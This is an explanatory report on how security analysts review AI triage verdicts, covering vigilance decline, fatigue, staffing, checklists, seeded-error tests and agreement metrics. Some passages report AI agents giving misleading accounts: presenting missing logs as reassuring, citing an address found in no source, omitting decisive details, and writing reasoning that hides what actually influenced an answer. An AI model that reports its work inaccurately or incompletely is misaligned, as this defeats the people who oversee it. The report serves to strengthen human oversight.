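People who watch for rare signals get worse at it over time, which psychologists call the vigilance decrement. Queueing formulas don't account for this, because they treat a reviewer's performance as constant throughout the day. Klein and Feltmate (2025), in *The vigilance decrement*, trace the research back to experiments that Mackworth published in 1948, in which people missed clearly more signals after the first half hour. A half-hour break, feedback on performance, or an interruption such as a telephone call reduced or removed the decline, but urging people to pay attention had no effect.

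Over time, people usually become more reluctant to report a signal. Psychologists still dispute whether people also get worse at recognising one, partly because temporary lapses in attention produce similar results. Either change would lead an analyst who spends hours approving "harmless" verdicts to approve more wrong ones.

Sawyer, Finomore and colleagues (2016), in *Cyber Vigilance*, measured how detection changed over time on a task meant to resemble network monitoring. Twenty-four volunteers watched lists of network addresses for 40 minutes and pressed a key when a new entry matched one already on the screen. They caught about 80% of the matches in each of the first three ten-minute periods and 69% in the last.

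The pace had a larger effect. Volunteers caught 89% of the matches when the screen changed 8 times a minute and 66% when it changed 16 times. At the faster pace, they caught only 56% when matches were rarer, appearing on 5% of screens.

These percentages won't apply directly to sign-off. The volunteers had three seconds to respond to a simple visual match and could not slow the display down, while an analyst can stop and open a log. Only six people took part at each combination of pace and frequency. But the experiment gives some reason to worry about a SOC that requires analysts to make quick approvals for long periods without a break.

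### Fatigue and burnout

Boston Consulting Group surveyed 1,488 American workers about the strain of using AI. *When Using AI Leads to "Brain Fry"* (Bedard, Kropp and colleagues, 2026) uses "brain fry" to mean mental fatigue from using or constantly monitoring AI tools. Workers whose AI tools needed a lot of oversight reported 14% more mental effort, 12% more fatigue and 19% more information overload (Rogelberg, 2026, *'AI brain fry' is real*).

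About 14% of the AI users had experienced "brain fry", according to The Decoder's *Study warns of "AI Brain Fry" as workers hit cognitive limits*. ITPro's *Concerns are mounting over the cognitive impact of AI* puts the figure at 16% for IT workers. Those affected reported 39% more major errors, and 34% of them intended to quit, compared with 25% of the others.

These findings all come from workers' self-reports. People with demanding jobs may both supervise more AI and get more tired, so the survey can't show that oversight causes the fatigue. BCG also sells advice on adopting AI.

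But the survey also found that people who used AI to replace repetitive tasks had burnout scores 15% lower. An agent that collects logs for an analyst may bring similar relief, but having the analyst approve 800 AI verdicts a day replaces one repetitive task with another.

Burnout was a problem in SOCs long before AI agents. Casoria and colleagues cite a figure that 70% of analysts with less than five years' experience leave within three years. Thurner and colleagues summarise field research that attributes burnout to workload, poor support from management and the volume of false alarms. In one study, however, participants complained less about false alarms than about managers caring about metrics while analysts cared about usable tools and the limits they worked under. *A Sociotechnical, Practitioner-Centered Approach to Technology Adoption in Cybersecurity Operations* (2026) describes three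 and a half years of anthropological research at several sites, which similarly found tension between tools, procedures and the organisation's expectations.

An AI triage agent that removes false alarms should help a great deal if they cause most of the burnout, but it may not if the metrics are to blame, because a manager can count sign-offs as easily as alerts. In Crowley's survey, 70% of respondents said their SOC reported the number of incidents handled, which made it the most common metric for the tenth year running.

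Tired analysts also check less. Interviewees told Thurner and colleagues that time pressure, burnout and fatigue were among the reasons people rely too much on a language model. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a study of how people oversee AI agents, participants short of time prioritized finishing the task over understanding how the AI had produced its output.

### Losing the skill to check

Lisanne Bainbridge argued in *Ironies of automation* (1983) that automating routine work leaves people with the hardest task, watching for the unexpected, while eroding the skill they need to do it. This summary of her paper comes from *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (2026).

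This argument applies to triage. An analyst who has investigated hundreds of ordinary logins knows which VPN services the staff use and what a payroll clerk does at the end of the month, which helps the analyst notice when something is wrong with a login. If the AI closes all the ordinary ones, a new analyst may never learn this. Some of Thurner and colleagues' interviewees thought that only experts could reliably spot a language model's errors. One analyst predicted that SOCs would produce a generation of staff who relied on the models completely and couldn't work without them.

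Turnover would speed this up. If most junior analysts leave within three years, a SOC could soon have few people who learned triage without AI.

The evidence that working with AI agents erodes people's skills is weak. The analyst was making a forecast, and although a participant in *Looks Fine to Me* reported that their coding skills were "getting rusty" because AI now wrote all their code, nobody tested those skills. A SOC can test its own analysts by giving them a set of past cases to investigate by hand before it introduces the agent, then repeating the exercise every six months with new cases of similar difficulty. Without the first round, the SOC couldn't tell whether a low score later meant that skills had declined or that they were never very good.

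### Planning a day

The organisation with 4,500 alerts a day might put 30 analysts on duty each day, for which it would have to employ at least 42. They could divide their 240 hours like this:

| Use of time | Hours |
|---|---|
| Reserve for surges, breaks and handovers (20%) | 48 |
| Investigating 450 AI-escalated alerts, at 20 minutes each | 150 |
| Reinvestigating 100 random AI-closed alerts without seeing the verdict, at 10 minutes each | 16.7 |
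| Signing off on other AI-closed alerts, at 2 minutes each | 25.3 |

The last row covers about 760 closures. Nobody looks at the remaining 3,190 that day.

A SOC should base these times on its own records, because headcount can be a poor guide to capacity. *Organizational Security Resource Estimation via Vulnerability Queueing* (2026) describes a method for estimating a security team's size and output from the times when jobs arrive and close. The team studied fixed software flaws instead of triaging alerts. Its estimated size stayed at about 110 people, while its capacity fell by more than half, from roughly 33 jobs a day to 14.

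#### Limiting the pace

If each review takes two minutes, an analyst can sign off on at most 30 closures an hour. The SOC should apply this cap per analyst per hour, because a daily cap lets analysts rush through the last hundred closures at the end of a shift.

The laboratory evidence that pace affects detection supports a cap, but does not establish what it should be. The two minutes used here is a guess. A SOC can replace it with a measured figure by planting known wrong closures in the queue, varying the pace between groups of analysts, and finding the pace at which analysts start to miss more of the planted errors.

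#### Rotating people

If 30 analysts share 25.3 hours of sign-off, each does about 50 minutes, which fits into two 25-minute blocks. Each block is shorter than the half hour after which the performance of Mackworth's subjects declined. Analysts can investigate escalations between blocks.

Experiments have tested rests and interruptions, but a difficult investigation is not a rest, so the benefit of switching to one from sign-off is only plausible. Analysts should finish an investigation before starting a block of sign-offs so that the schedule doesn't interrupt the more important work. Klein and Feltmate list sleep loss among the things that make attention fall faster, which is a reason to move low-risk sign-off out of the night shift if those alerts can safely wait until morning.

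Longer rotations, such as a week spent hunting for intruders or tuning rules, may help keep staff. When Crowley asked what worked best for retaining staff, 26% of respondents chose meaningful work and 11% chose regular changes of role. These are opinions, and the survey did not compare SOCs that rotate people with those that don't.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) proposes using planted errors to decide when a reviewer needs a break, a different task or more training. The idea is reasonable, but a single miss is weak evidence about one person. In Microsoft's trial, a rule requiring a break after one miss would have applied to almost half of the analysts who saw the AI's verdicts. A SOC would need several results from each analyst, or could pool results across analysts to find out whether the whole team misses more late in a block.

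Feedback also reduced the decline in performance during vigilance experiments, so analysts should learn which planted attacks they missed. But in the visual searches described earlier, constant feedback made people more reluctant to report rare targets, and showing analysts a running score on every closure could have the same effect.

#### Working without the AI

The 100 random closures are the SOC's audit sample. Analysts investigate them without seeing the AI's verdict, so they also provide practice. Each analyst gets about three a day.

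Nearly all of these alerts will be harmless, so analysts will learn from them what normal activity looks like but get little practice with attacks. To get that practice, each analyst could investigate one escalated alert a day before opening the AI's findings. This will take longer than usual, which may be too risky for an urgent alert. The suggestion follows from Bainbridge's argument, but one a day is a guess at how many unaided cases an analyst needs to stay competent.

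### Deciding what goes unreviewed

Even on an ordinary day, this plan leaves 3,190 closures unreviewed, and a surge will add more. If the SOC does not specify which alerts to skip, analysts will decide for themselves. Ndichu and colleagues report that overloaded analysts suppress whole categories of alerts, skim by severity and rely on their tools' scores, which leaves gaps that a skilled attacker can exploit.

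The manager should therefore write the rule in advance. For this organisation, it might read:

- Analysts deal with escalated alerts first, however long the sign-off queue becomes.
- Closures that need a signature under the SOC's policy stay open until somebody has reviewed them. If the oldest has waited two hours, the shift lead calls in the reserve.
- The random audit continues during a surge, because an intruder may have caused the surge as cover.
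- Analysts give up sign-off on the remaining closures first. Software picks at random which of these they still see, so that nobody can choose the easy ones and an attacker cannot predict the choice.
- The record of an unseen closure says "closed by AI, not reviewed" and carries no analyst's name.

The two-hour limit suits low-risk alerts. An administrator account needs a much shorter one.

The reserve can cover an afternoon's overload but not a permanent shortage of review time. If 900 closures a day need a signature and analysts have time for only 760, the backlog grows by 140 a day and reaches almost 1,000 in a week. To stop it growing, the SOC has to find nearly five more hours of analysts' time a day or tune its detection rules to produce fewer alerts. If it can do neither, someone with the authority to accept the risk has to change the policy so that some of those alerts can close unsigned.

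## Reviewing a single AI verdict

An analyst can approve an AI verdict in a few seconds by reading the card and agreeing with it. Checking the verdict properly takes longer because the analyst also has to find out what the AI didn't search for and which logs were missing.

The same six steps work for AI-closed and AI-escalated alerts:

1. Read the raw alert before the AI's verdict, and note what happened, when, and on which machine or account.
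2. List what would have to be true for the activity to be harmless.
3. For each item, check that the AI searched for it and that the log existed for that period.
4. Open at least one original record, preferably the one the verdict depends on most.
5. Look for other alerts on the same account, machine or outside address.
6. Write down which checks were made and which were not.

The steps follow from the failures described earlier, but they have not been tested together. In *'Give Me Structure'*, Kersten, Mulders and colleagues (2023) report that first-line analysts rely mostly on tacit knowledge and that their methods can differ greatly. The researchers worked with a commercial SOC on a four-stage process to make investigations more consistent. Kersten, Beelen and colleagues had analysts think aloud while investigating alerts, and they note that little is known about which information analysts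 consider and when.

Reading the raw alert first lets the analyst form a view before the AI's label can influence it. The alert may also hold the only evidence. Tsegai and colleagues warn the agents in their AIDA system that a scan may leave no trace beyond the alert's own details, such as the web pages requested or the name a visiting program gives for itself. A summary can leave these out. But the raw alert isn't always enough. In their main test, 3 of the 225 attack alerts were identical, except for the time and process number, to log lines labelled harmless in the same data, and AIDA missed all three.

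The analyst has to supply the list in step 2, since the AI's timeline covers only the searches it made. The list will often include local facts, such as what a machine is for or whether somebody had approved maintenance that night.

Step 3 is easier if the tool distinguishes a search that ran and found nothing from one that failed. AIDA records these separately, but a console may show "no results" for both. To test whether a log existed, an analyst can search the same log and period for something that must be there, such as any traffic from the same office.

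### An AI-closed alert with a missing network log

This case is invented, but its alert is modelled on a real one in *It is Not Yet Another Tool*, the field study from a university SOC.

At 14:01, a network sensor at the manufacturing firm reports a connection from a finance department laptop to an address ending in trycloudflare.com. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, issues these addresses for tunnels, which let people reach a computer that has no public address. Developers use tunnels to show colleagues unfinished websites, but attackers also use them to control infected machines.

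The AI closes the alert. According to its card, Cloudflare is a reputable company, no threat list includes the address, a web browser made the connection, and the firewall log shows no large transfers or repeated connections.

The analyst reads the sensor's alert first, writes down four conditions, and only then opens the AI's timeline to fill in the rest of this table:

| For the alert to be harmless | Where the AI searched | Did the records exist? | Result |
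|---|---|---|---|
| An ordinary program made the connection | The laptop's activity log | Yes | A browser, at 14:01 |
| The laptop sent little data and did not keep reconnecting | The firewall log | No entries from any machine between 13:20 and 15:05 | Unknown |
| The employee had a business reason to visit the site | Nowhere | Not applicable | Unknown |
| Nothing else was wrong with the laptop or the account | Alerts from the past 24 hours | Yes | No other alerts |

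The firewall search returned nothing, which should have made anyone suspicious. The sensor had recorded a connection at 14:01, so a complete firewall log would contain at least that one. The AI reported the empty result as reassuring.

The analyst opens the laptop's activity log, which confirms the browser and the time. It also shows that the employee reached the site by clicking a link in an email, a detail missing from the card. On the phone, the employee says a supplier had sent some drawings. That is plausible, but a person who had fallen for a phishing email would honestly give the same answer.

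A search for other alerts over the past week finds nothing. The analyst still can't close the alert, because nobody knows how much data left the laptop or whether the supplier sent the email. The note reads:

> This alert remains open and has been passed to tier 2. The laptop log confirms that a browser opened the site from an emailed link. The employee says the link came from a supplier, but this has not been confirmed with the supplier. The firewall log is missing from 13:20 to 15:05, so we don't know what data, if any, was sent. There have been no other alerts on this laptop or account in seven days.

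The analyst should also report the missing log. The AI may have closed other alerts from those 105 minutes without the log's evidence, and somebody needs to reopen them.

### An AI-escalated alert

Tsegai and colleagues report a test case in which the first agent's verdict was to escalate a harmless alert about a successful login recorded by a mail server. The agent found seven successful logins to the account within three minutes, all from one internal address, and classified the activity as an attack with 95% confidence. Its stated reasons were that the logins came too close together for a person and that they matched "Valid Accounts", a catalogued technique in which intruders use real passwords.

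AIDA's other agents overruled this verdict. In a SOC without such a second stage, the alert would go to an analyst, who could follow the same six steps.

The raw alert is for an ordinary successful login, which the detection tool rated 3 out of 15 for severity. The login would be harmless if the employee's own mail program had made the connections. Mail programs often open several connections at once and reconnect without anyone typing a password, so the timing is weak evidence of an attack. The "Valid Accounts" label adds no information because it applies to every successful login.

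The AI's searches found no failed logins and no logins from outside the network. This absence is useful evidence because the same log recorded seven successful logins, so it was evidently working.

The printed exchange shows no check of whose computer had that internal address. An intruder who had stolen the password and controlled another machine on the network could also log in without a failed attempt. The analyst should look up the address in the firm's register of devices. If the computer belongs to the employee and nothing else is wrong with it, the analyst can close the alert. If it belongs to someone else, the escalation should stand, because that is a stronger reason to escalate than the one the AI gave.

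Closing an AI-escalated alert deserves as much care as approving an AI closure. If the analyst is wrong, an alert about a real attack leaves the queue even though the AI escalated it correctly.

### What analysts at one university kept and changed

*It is Not Yet Another Tool* (published in September 2026) gives the most detailed account of how analysts treat AI verdicts in daily work. Two doctoral students at the University of South Florida spent 14 months as tier 1 analysts in the SOC of a large university and built an AI agent to fit that work. The agent searches the SOC's logs and outside threat databases, then drafts a closing report with a verdict and a recommended action. It can't change anything in the SOC's systems, so an analyst has to close each ticket.

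Six other analysts used the agent during the last four months. The researchers compared its drafts with the reports analysts filed on 108 tickets. Two researchers independently coded the first 30 tickets, then compared answers to settle the definitions. They also coded the other 78 independently and agreed on 99% of those decisions.

Analysts reused some or all of the AI's text in 91% of closing reports, but kept its verdict in 67% and its recommended action in 69%. Many analysts kept the evidence and made the decision themselves, so a report full of AI text is only a weak sign that the analyst accepted the AI's conclusion.

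The paper's counts also allow a full comparison of the verdicts:

| AI's draft verdict | Analyst filed "harmless" | Analyst filed "uncertain" | Analyst filed "malicious" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | 38 | 0 | 0 | 38 |
| Uncertain | 26 | 12 | 2 | 40 |
| Malicious | 7 | 1 | 22 | 30 |

Analysts changed 36 verdicts and made 34 of them less serious. They also removed the recommended action from 34 tickets and never added a stronger one.

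Analysts approved all 38 of the AI's "harmless" drafts. The AI may have been right every time, but sign-off on closures is meant to catch wrong ones, and the study contains no example of an analyst doing so.

#### Deleted uncertainty

On 26 tickets, analysts deleted the AI's stated uncertainty and closed the alert as harmless. Fifteen of these concerned Cloudflare tunnels. Students at the university run their own devices, and it is normal for them to set up tunnels. The researchers conclude that the AI lacked this local context.

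That is probably right for most of the tickets. But an intruder can easily hide in activity that is common on a network, and knowing that students often use tunnels doesn't show that a student set up this one. An analyst could close the alert and record the doubt in a note such as "Closed because tunnels are common on the student network. User not identified."

#### The seven conflicts

The researchers found one clear AI error among the seven alerts that the AI called malicious and the analyst filed as harmless. A Windows computer had contacted a legitimate service that tells computers their public internet address. A detection rule flags this because password-stealing malware also uses such services. The alert included a link to a page about one malware sample as background. The AI wrote its report as if that sample were on the computer, although it had found no matching program activity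 there. Anyone reading the raw alert closely could see that the link was only a reference.

The researchers regard the other six as judgment calls. Five depended on how much an outside address's clean reputation should count against a rule for malicious traffic. In four of those five, the firewall had already blocked the traffic, so either the AI or the analyst may have been judging whether it was an attack while the other judged whether it needed action. A separate label for blocked attacks would remove some of this confusion.

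#### Signs of checking

In one ticket, the AI cited a suspicious web address that was not in the alert or any search result. The analyst discovered this by asking where the address had come from. The researchers interpret this as a sign that analysts stayed vigilant, but it is only one case.

On 51 of the 108 tickets, the analyst attached at least one image that the AI had not captured, so the analyst had probably opened a source independently. On 12, the analyst filled in details about a device, user or message that the AI's tools had failed to find. These counts suggest that analysts often did more than approve the draft, but many tickets show no visible sign of a separate check.

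#### Limits of the study

Nobody independently reinvestigated the tickets, so the study can't show how often the analysts or the AI were right. Analysts chose which tickets to give the AI and may have picked those they expected it to handle well. Three of the six analysts handled 100 of the 108 tickets. The researchers also gave the tool only to analysts the SOC's managers considered more experienced, to reduce the risk of missed errors. Newer staff at a busier SOC might check the AI's work less.

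The tool had no official approval, and analysts used it at their own risk. The researchers acknowledge that this may have made the analysts more cautious than they would be with a tool their managers had endorsed. The researchers also built the agent they studied.

Analysts could also rewrite the AI's instructions. On the 55 tickets where they used their own version, the typical closing report matched the AI's draft much more closely than under the original instructions. The drafts may have been better, or may only have read more like what the analyst would have written. Either way, once analysts have shaped the AI to their own habits, it is a poor independent check on those habits.

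### Evidence an analyst can check

At first, the university's agent reported its search results as text. The text was correct, but analysts were reluctant to rely on it, and one insisted on repeating the searches by hand. The researchers then had the agent open the page behind each search and attach a screenshot to the draft.

Analysts used the agent more after the change. It had been available for more than four weeks before then, but they had used it on only three of the 108 tickets. By the last four weeks the researchers tracked, they were using it on 48% of all the SOC's tickets.

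Those three tickets are too few to usefully compare drafts from before and after the change. The low uptake and what analysts told the researchers are better evidence that the screenshots mattered. But analysts also had more time to get used to the tool, and the researchers introduced a new report layout in July, so the screenshots may not explain the whole rise.

The language model could not have invented the screenshots, because it produced only text and separate software captured the images. A screenshot also shows how the AI searched. One analyst saw from a screenshot of an empty search that the AI had looked in only one type of log, which the text "no results" would not have revealed. But a screenshot proves only what a source displayed for one search. It can't show that the AI chose the right search, and an analyst can paste it into a report without looking at it. On 78 tickets, analysts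 kept every screenshot, but the study did not measure how carefully they read them.

A claim is checkable if it points to a record that another person can open and that could prove the claim wrong. "The laptop's log shows a browser connecting at 14:01" meets this test, but "The activity is consistent with normal business use" doesn't, however reasonable it sounds, because it points to no record.

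Vendors and researchers sometimes call a verdict "auditable" when it comes with readable reasons. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Dense Reasoning for Efficient and Auditable Security Alert Triage*, describe a system that gives three to five short points with each verdict. To create its training examples, they had a language model explain the classification of each alert, then kept the steps that most affected the model's prediction. The points may mention facts an analyst can look up, but a point can be short and influence the model's prediction and still be false, so the analyst still needs the records behind it.

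#### Details that a summary leaves out

A report can also mislead by leaving out a detail, even when every sentence in it is true. A reviewer has to know what was in the source to notice the omission.

Kramer, Rosique and colleagues (2025), in *Integrating Large Language Models into Security Incident Response*, asked security analysts at Google to compare AI-written summaries of 50 past incidents with those their colleagues had written at the time. The analysts read the full ticket first. In 211 comparisons, they noted missing details in the AI's version 73 times (35%) and factual errors 89 times (42%). For malware incidents, the rate of missing details was 62%.

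Some of these mistakes would change a decision. One AI summary implied that the security tools had blocked a piece of malware before it ran, when its first stage had already run. Another left out that investigators had found no sign that anyone had used an exposed key. An analyst editing a third summary noticed that the AI had written that the ticket was closed because no action was needed. According to the closing note, the investigation had ended for lack of data. As in the tunnel case, the AI treated missing evidence as evidence of safety.

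The study used Gemini 1.5 Flash, which is now several generations old, so current models probably have lower error rates. The instructions also asked for two or three sentences without technical words, which must account for some of the omissions. People also leave out details. In 41% of comparisons, analysts credited the AI's summary with relevant details, many of which the human version lacked.

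AI drafts improved the final reports when analysts corrected them. Two analysts who had not taken part in the earlier experiments preferred the corrected drafts to the original human summaries in 77% of 150 comparisons. However, the analysts who corrected the drafts had the full tickets, and they had to make at least a small factual correction to 59% of the drafts.

One analyst valued writing summaries by hand because it let them check that the investigation had answered every question. A SOC could keep some of that benefit by having the AI draft the evidence section and the analyst write the conclusion and the list of gaps.

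### What no reviewer can inspect

An analyst can't tell whether the reasons on the card produced the verdict. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026) reviews experiments on the reasoning that models write out before they answer. In one, researchers put a suggested answer into the question. The models usually adopted it, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it only about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%.

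Both models date from early 2025, and Barez and colleagues cite a criticism that such tests can overstate the problem. Newer models may report more of what influenced them. But a triage agent also receives hints, such as a low severity score or an earlier analyst's note that an account is "noisy". If one of these determined the verdict, the card might list other reasons.

Written reasoning also gives a poor indication of which steps mattered. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, tested this on maths problems. They restarted a model many times from each point in its reasoning and counted how often it reached the same final answer. If *V* is that share before a step and *Q* is the share after it, the importance of the step is:

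*A* = *Q* − *V*

In one solution, the model twice wrote that it might have made a mistake, in nearly the same words. The first instance did not change the share, but the second raised it from about 52% to 94%, an importance of 0.42. When Du and colleagues asked other language models to pick out the important steps from the text, the more capable ones beat a simple baseline but fell well short of what was possible. The experiment did not involve security alerts or human readers, but an analyst reading a list of reasons has no obvious advantage over those models.

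A reviewer also can't inspect activity that no log recorded. Checking that a log existed shows that it was working, but not that it would have captured an intruder's actions. The laptop's activity log in the tunnel case could be complete and still not show what the employee typed into the site.

An analyst can judge an alert without knowing the model's real reasons if the records are good enough. For example, if they show that an employee's own mail program made the seven logins behind an alert, the alert is harmless however the AI reached its verdict. A convincing explanation from the AI can't establish whether the alert is harmless when the records don't show what made the logins.

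### What a signature should claim

An honest signature describes the analyst's own work. It should not vouch for the AI's reasoning, which the analyst can't see, or promise that no attack took place. What it can claim depends on what the analyst did:

| What the analyst did | What the signature can claim |
|---|---|
| Read only the AI's card | "Accepted the AI's verdict. Opened no records." |
| Read the raw alert and opened the main record | "Confirmed the main finding in the laptop's log. Accepted the AI's other findings unchecked." |
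| Completed all six steps | "Checked each condition for a harmless explanation. Any gaps are listed below." |
| Investigated before seeing the verdict | "Reached this verdict independently of the AI." |

With two minutes per closure, as in the staffing plan above, an analyst will seldom get past the second row. The note should then record only what the analyst checked, so that later investigators know which findings nobody checked.

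A SOC can state in its policy which row each kind of alert requires. The second row might be enough for an unusual login to an ordinary account, but the same login to an administrator account should require all six steps. If the analyst didn't have time for the required review, the alert should stay open. The first row should never count as human approval, because the analyst has only added a name to the AI's verdict.

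The ticket form can help the analyst record the review, with one field for the records they opened, one for missing logs and unchecked items, and one for the reason for their decision in their own words. The AI should not fill in any of these fields. If it drafts the list of checks, an analyst in a hurry may sign for work that only the AI did.

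## Checking whether sign-off has become a formality

An analyst can fill in every field of a sign-off form without looking at anything. One SOC manager told Thurner and colleagues how this could become a habit. People use a language model in daily life and it works, so they start to trust it at work too. One day they skip a review because that is easier, then they skip it "again and again", until the model is making more and more of the decisions without anybody noticing.

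The manager was only predicting this, but a few interviewees admitted that they didn't always verify a model's output. The real number may be higher, because people tend to overstate how carefully they check. The interviewees blamed time pressure, fatigue, long familiarity with the tool, explanations that sound coherent even when they are wrong, and a weaker sense of personal accountability when an AI is involved in the decision.

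### What a real review requires

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, argue that a person oversees an AI system effectively if and only if they meet four conditions. Applied to sign-off, these are:

- **Causal power.** The analyst can change the outcome. A "reject" button that only adds a comment to a closed ticket doesn't count.
- **Epistemic access.** The analyst knows enough about the situation to decide, which takes training and permission to open the original logs.
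- **Self-control.** The analyst can choose what to do and carry it out. Severe lack of sleep can prevent this, and so can a job so dull that anyone's mind would wander.
- **Fitting intentions.** The analyst wants to catch wrong closures. A bonus for tickets closed gives them a reason to want something else.

Sterz and colleagues hold that the first three conditions together make a person morally responsible. By that standard, an analyst who had no access to the logs isn't morally responsible for missing what was in them, even if their name is on the ticket. People's own sense of responsibility seems to work similarly. In the experiment in *Don't blame me* (2026), participants oversaw a drone that crashed. Those without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and saw a weaker link between their actions and the crash.

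*What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), draft guidance from Britain's data protection regulator, the ICO, lists similar conditions. A reviewer should assess the decision while it can still change, have the authority to alter it, understand the system's limitations and take the relevant data into account. The organisation should record how the person was involved. Occasional spot checks are not enough, because they leave some decisions without human involvement. The guidance covers significant decisions about people, such as refusing someone credit, so it applies to most security alerts only by analogy. In November 2026 the ICO's report *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still listed the regulator's guidance on AI and automated decisions as forthcoming.

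The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* includes a recruitment case study that closely parallels AI-closed alerts. A tool rates job candidates red, amber or green. The hiring manager is trained to review all the scores but concentrates on the green candidates and only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO treats those rejections as solely automated, even though a person clicked the button. Analysts in a SOC can likewise review escalations carefully but only glance at closures.

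Reviewers also need to know that they can overrule the AI without negative consequences. The ICO has made this point, according to Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019). Even a small burden can matter. Sterz and colleagues suggest that people who have to file a report after every override may let a wrong output stand. A ticket form has the same flaw if it requires a written reason for reopening an alert but not for approving its closure. Both choices should take equal effort.

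In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2021) surveyed 41 policies and concluded from research on human-algorithm interaction that people can't reliably perform the oversight these policies expect. Green argues that the policies therefore do harm by creating a false sense of security and letting vendors and agencies shift blame to junior staff. Sterz and colleagues consider the evidence mixed and point to cases where operators caught automated systems' errors.

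Green would require evidence that a form of oversight works before anyone relies on it. Green wrote about government decisions, such as whether to release a defendant before trial, where the right answer is often disputed. A SOC can usually test its reviewers more easily, because it can plant an attack and see who notices. It could run these tests while the AI is still running silently.

### Why agreement rates mislead

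The easiest figure to collect is how often analysts agree with the AI, but it is a poor measure of whether they are actually reviewing alerts. If the AI is right about 999 of every 1,000 alerts it closes, a perfect reviewer agrees with it 99.9% of the time, and a reviewer who approves everything unread agrees 100% of the time.

In the staffing plan above, each analyst signs off on about 25 closures a day. A perfect reviewer would have a reason to overrule the AI about once every 40 working days, and would have a 22% chance of going 60 working days without a reason to overrule it.

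A lower agreement rate isn't reassuring either, because analysts may be overruling correct verdicts. Based on the error rates that Bono reports, analysts who saw the AI's verdicts in Microsoft's phishing trial agreed with about 84% of the "harmless" ones. The average analyst overruled about 3.2 of 20 such verdicts, but about 2.7 of those had been correct, and analysts accepted nearly half of the incorrect "harmless" verdicts.

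If a manager responds by demanding that analysts overrule at least 5% of verdicts, they can meet the target by reopening alerts at random.

Coding agents, which write and run software for a programmer, raise the same problem. Many ask permission before they run a command or change a file. Most requests are harmless, so a programmer could approve nearly all of them after reading each one or out of habit, and the log of approvals would look the same. Each request also interrupts the programmer's work, which is a reason to answer it quickly. Some tools let the programmer allow a class of commands in advance. That removes the check, but at least nobody can later mistake those commands for ones a person reviewed.

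### Time spent and records opened

Review times raised doubts about how doctors at the American health insurer Cigna were checking claims. In 2023, ProPublica reported that they had denied more than 300,000 claims in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna's system let doctors reject a claim on medical grounds without opening the patient's file, although many states require a doctor to review such claims first. A former Cigna doctor described the work as "click and submit" and said that 50 denials took 10 seconds, according to *Cigna physicians deny claims en masse without reading them* in the trade publication Becker's.

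Patients sued Cigna, accusing it in the *Joint Scheduling Report* (2025) of denying thousands of claims "en masse without meaningful medical review". Cigna (2025) denies that its decisions on the plaintiffs' claims broke federal benefits law and that the system, called PxDx, is an "algorithm". In March 2025 a federal judge dismissed part of the case but let some plaintiffs pursue claims of unfair competition and breach of fiduciary duty. Courthouse News' *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025) reports that the judge pointed to Cigna's own requirement that a doctor evaluate the need for care.

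One plaintiff left the case in August 2026 (*Stipulation of Dismissal of Plaintiff Abdulhussein Abbas*, 2026). Later that month, the remaining two and Cigna asked for more time (*Joint Stipulation*, 2026). The parties had not finished arguing over whether the suit could proceed as a class action, so the allegation that the reviews were meaningless remains unproven.

A SOC has to check its own approval times because nobody appeals a closed alert, whereas a patient whose claim Cigna denies at least gets a bill and can appeal.

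To check whether sign-off has become a formality, the SOC first needs to know the minimum time a review takes. Most people take about 40 seconds to read a 150-word card, and opening a log takes longer. The SOC can ask several experienced analysts to do the required checks as fast as they can on a few dozen alerts of one kind, and use the fastest time as the minimum for that kind. An approval made in well under that time can't have included the required checks.

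The SOC should check the time spent on each approval, not only the average. If an analyst approves 50 closures in 5 seconds each and spends nearly 4 minutes on each of another 50, the average is 2 minutes, which looks reasonable. A burst of quick approvals can also have an innocent explanation. If one faulty update sets off 200 identical alerts, an analyst can investigate the update once and close the alerts together, provided that each ticket links to that investigation.

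Next, the SOC can check whether the analyst opened any original records. Many security tools log the searches users run and the pages they view, and the SOC can compare those logs with the tickets. If a note reads "Confirmed the main finding in the laptop's log" but the analyst never opened that log, the note is false.

A five-second approval with no records opened is strong evidence that nobody reviewed the alert. A longer approval time and opened records are only weak evidence of a review, because an analyst can leave a ticket open during lunch or open a log without reading it.

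### Seeded wrong verdicts

A seeded test directly measures whether reviewers catch errors. A tester adds an alert from a real or staged attack, marked "harmless" by the AI, to the sign-off queue and records whether the reviewer approves it.

Airports have long done something similar, using software to insert the image of a gun, knife or bomb into the X-ray of a real passenger's bag. The screener then finds out that the image was a test, whether or not they flagged the bag. This gives screeners a score and practice at finding targets they would otherwise almost never see. However, they may mostly learn to find the images in the software's library, much like the students in Becker and colleagues' experiment.

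A security alert is harder to fake than an X-ray image of a bag, because a good reviewer will open the logs. If the planted attack appears only on the AI's card, the most careful analysts will find no trace of it in the logs and may reasonably conclude that the alert is a glitch. If the test reuses an old intrusion, analysts may remember it or notice the dates. The best test alerts probably come from penetration testers who stage an attack on the live network, so that every log contains the right traces.

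The SOC then needs a convincing wrong verdict. It can borrow the explanation from a similar harmless case, as Bono did, or use wrong verdicts that its agent gave during replay tests. The seeds should also require different checks to catch, such as reading the raw alert, opening a log, or noticing that a log is missing.

Somebody outside the shift has to keep a list of the seeds and, when an analyst escalates one, step in before anybody disconnects a server. The SOC should never plant a "harmless" verdict on a real intruder's ongoing attack, since a reviewer who missed it would give the intruder more time.

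#### How many seeds are enough

Suppose an analyst catches 11 of 20 seeded errors, or 55%. With so few seeded errors, luck has a large effect on the score, and the 95% confidence interval for the analyst's true catch rate runs from about 32% to 77%. An analyst who normally catches a third of wrong closures and one who normally catches three-quarters could both get this score, so it can't support a judgment about an individual.

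The interval narrows as the results add up:

| Seeds caught | Catch rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 20 | 0% | 0% to 17% |
| 11 of 20 | 55% | 32% to 77% |
| 55 of 100 | 55% | 45% to 65% |
| 330 of 600 | 55% | 51% to 59% |

An analyst who receives one seed a week needs about two years to reach 100. The 42 analysts in the staffing plan would together produce about 600 results in 14 weeks, which is enough to judge the sign-off arrangement but not individual analysts. The true interval for the team will be somewhat wider than the table shows, because results from the same analyst or on the same seed tend to be similar.

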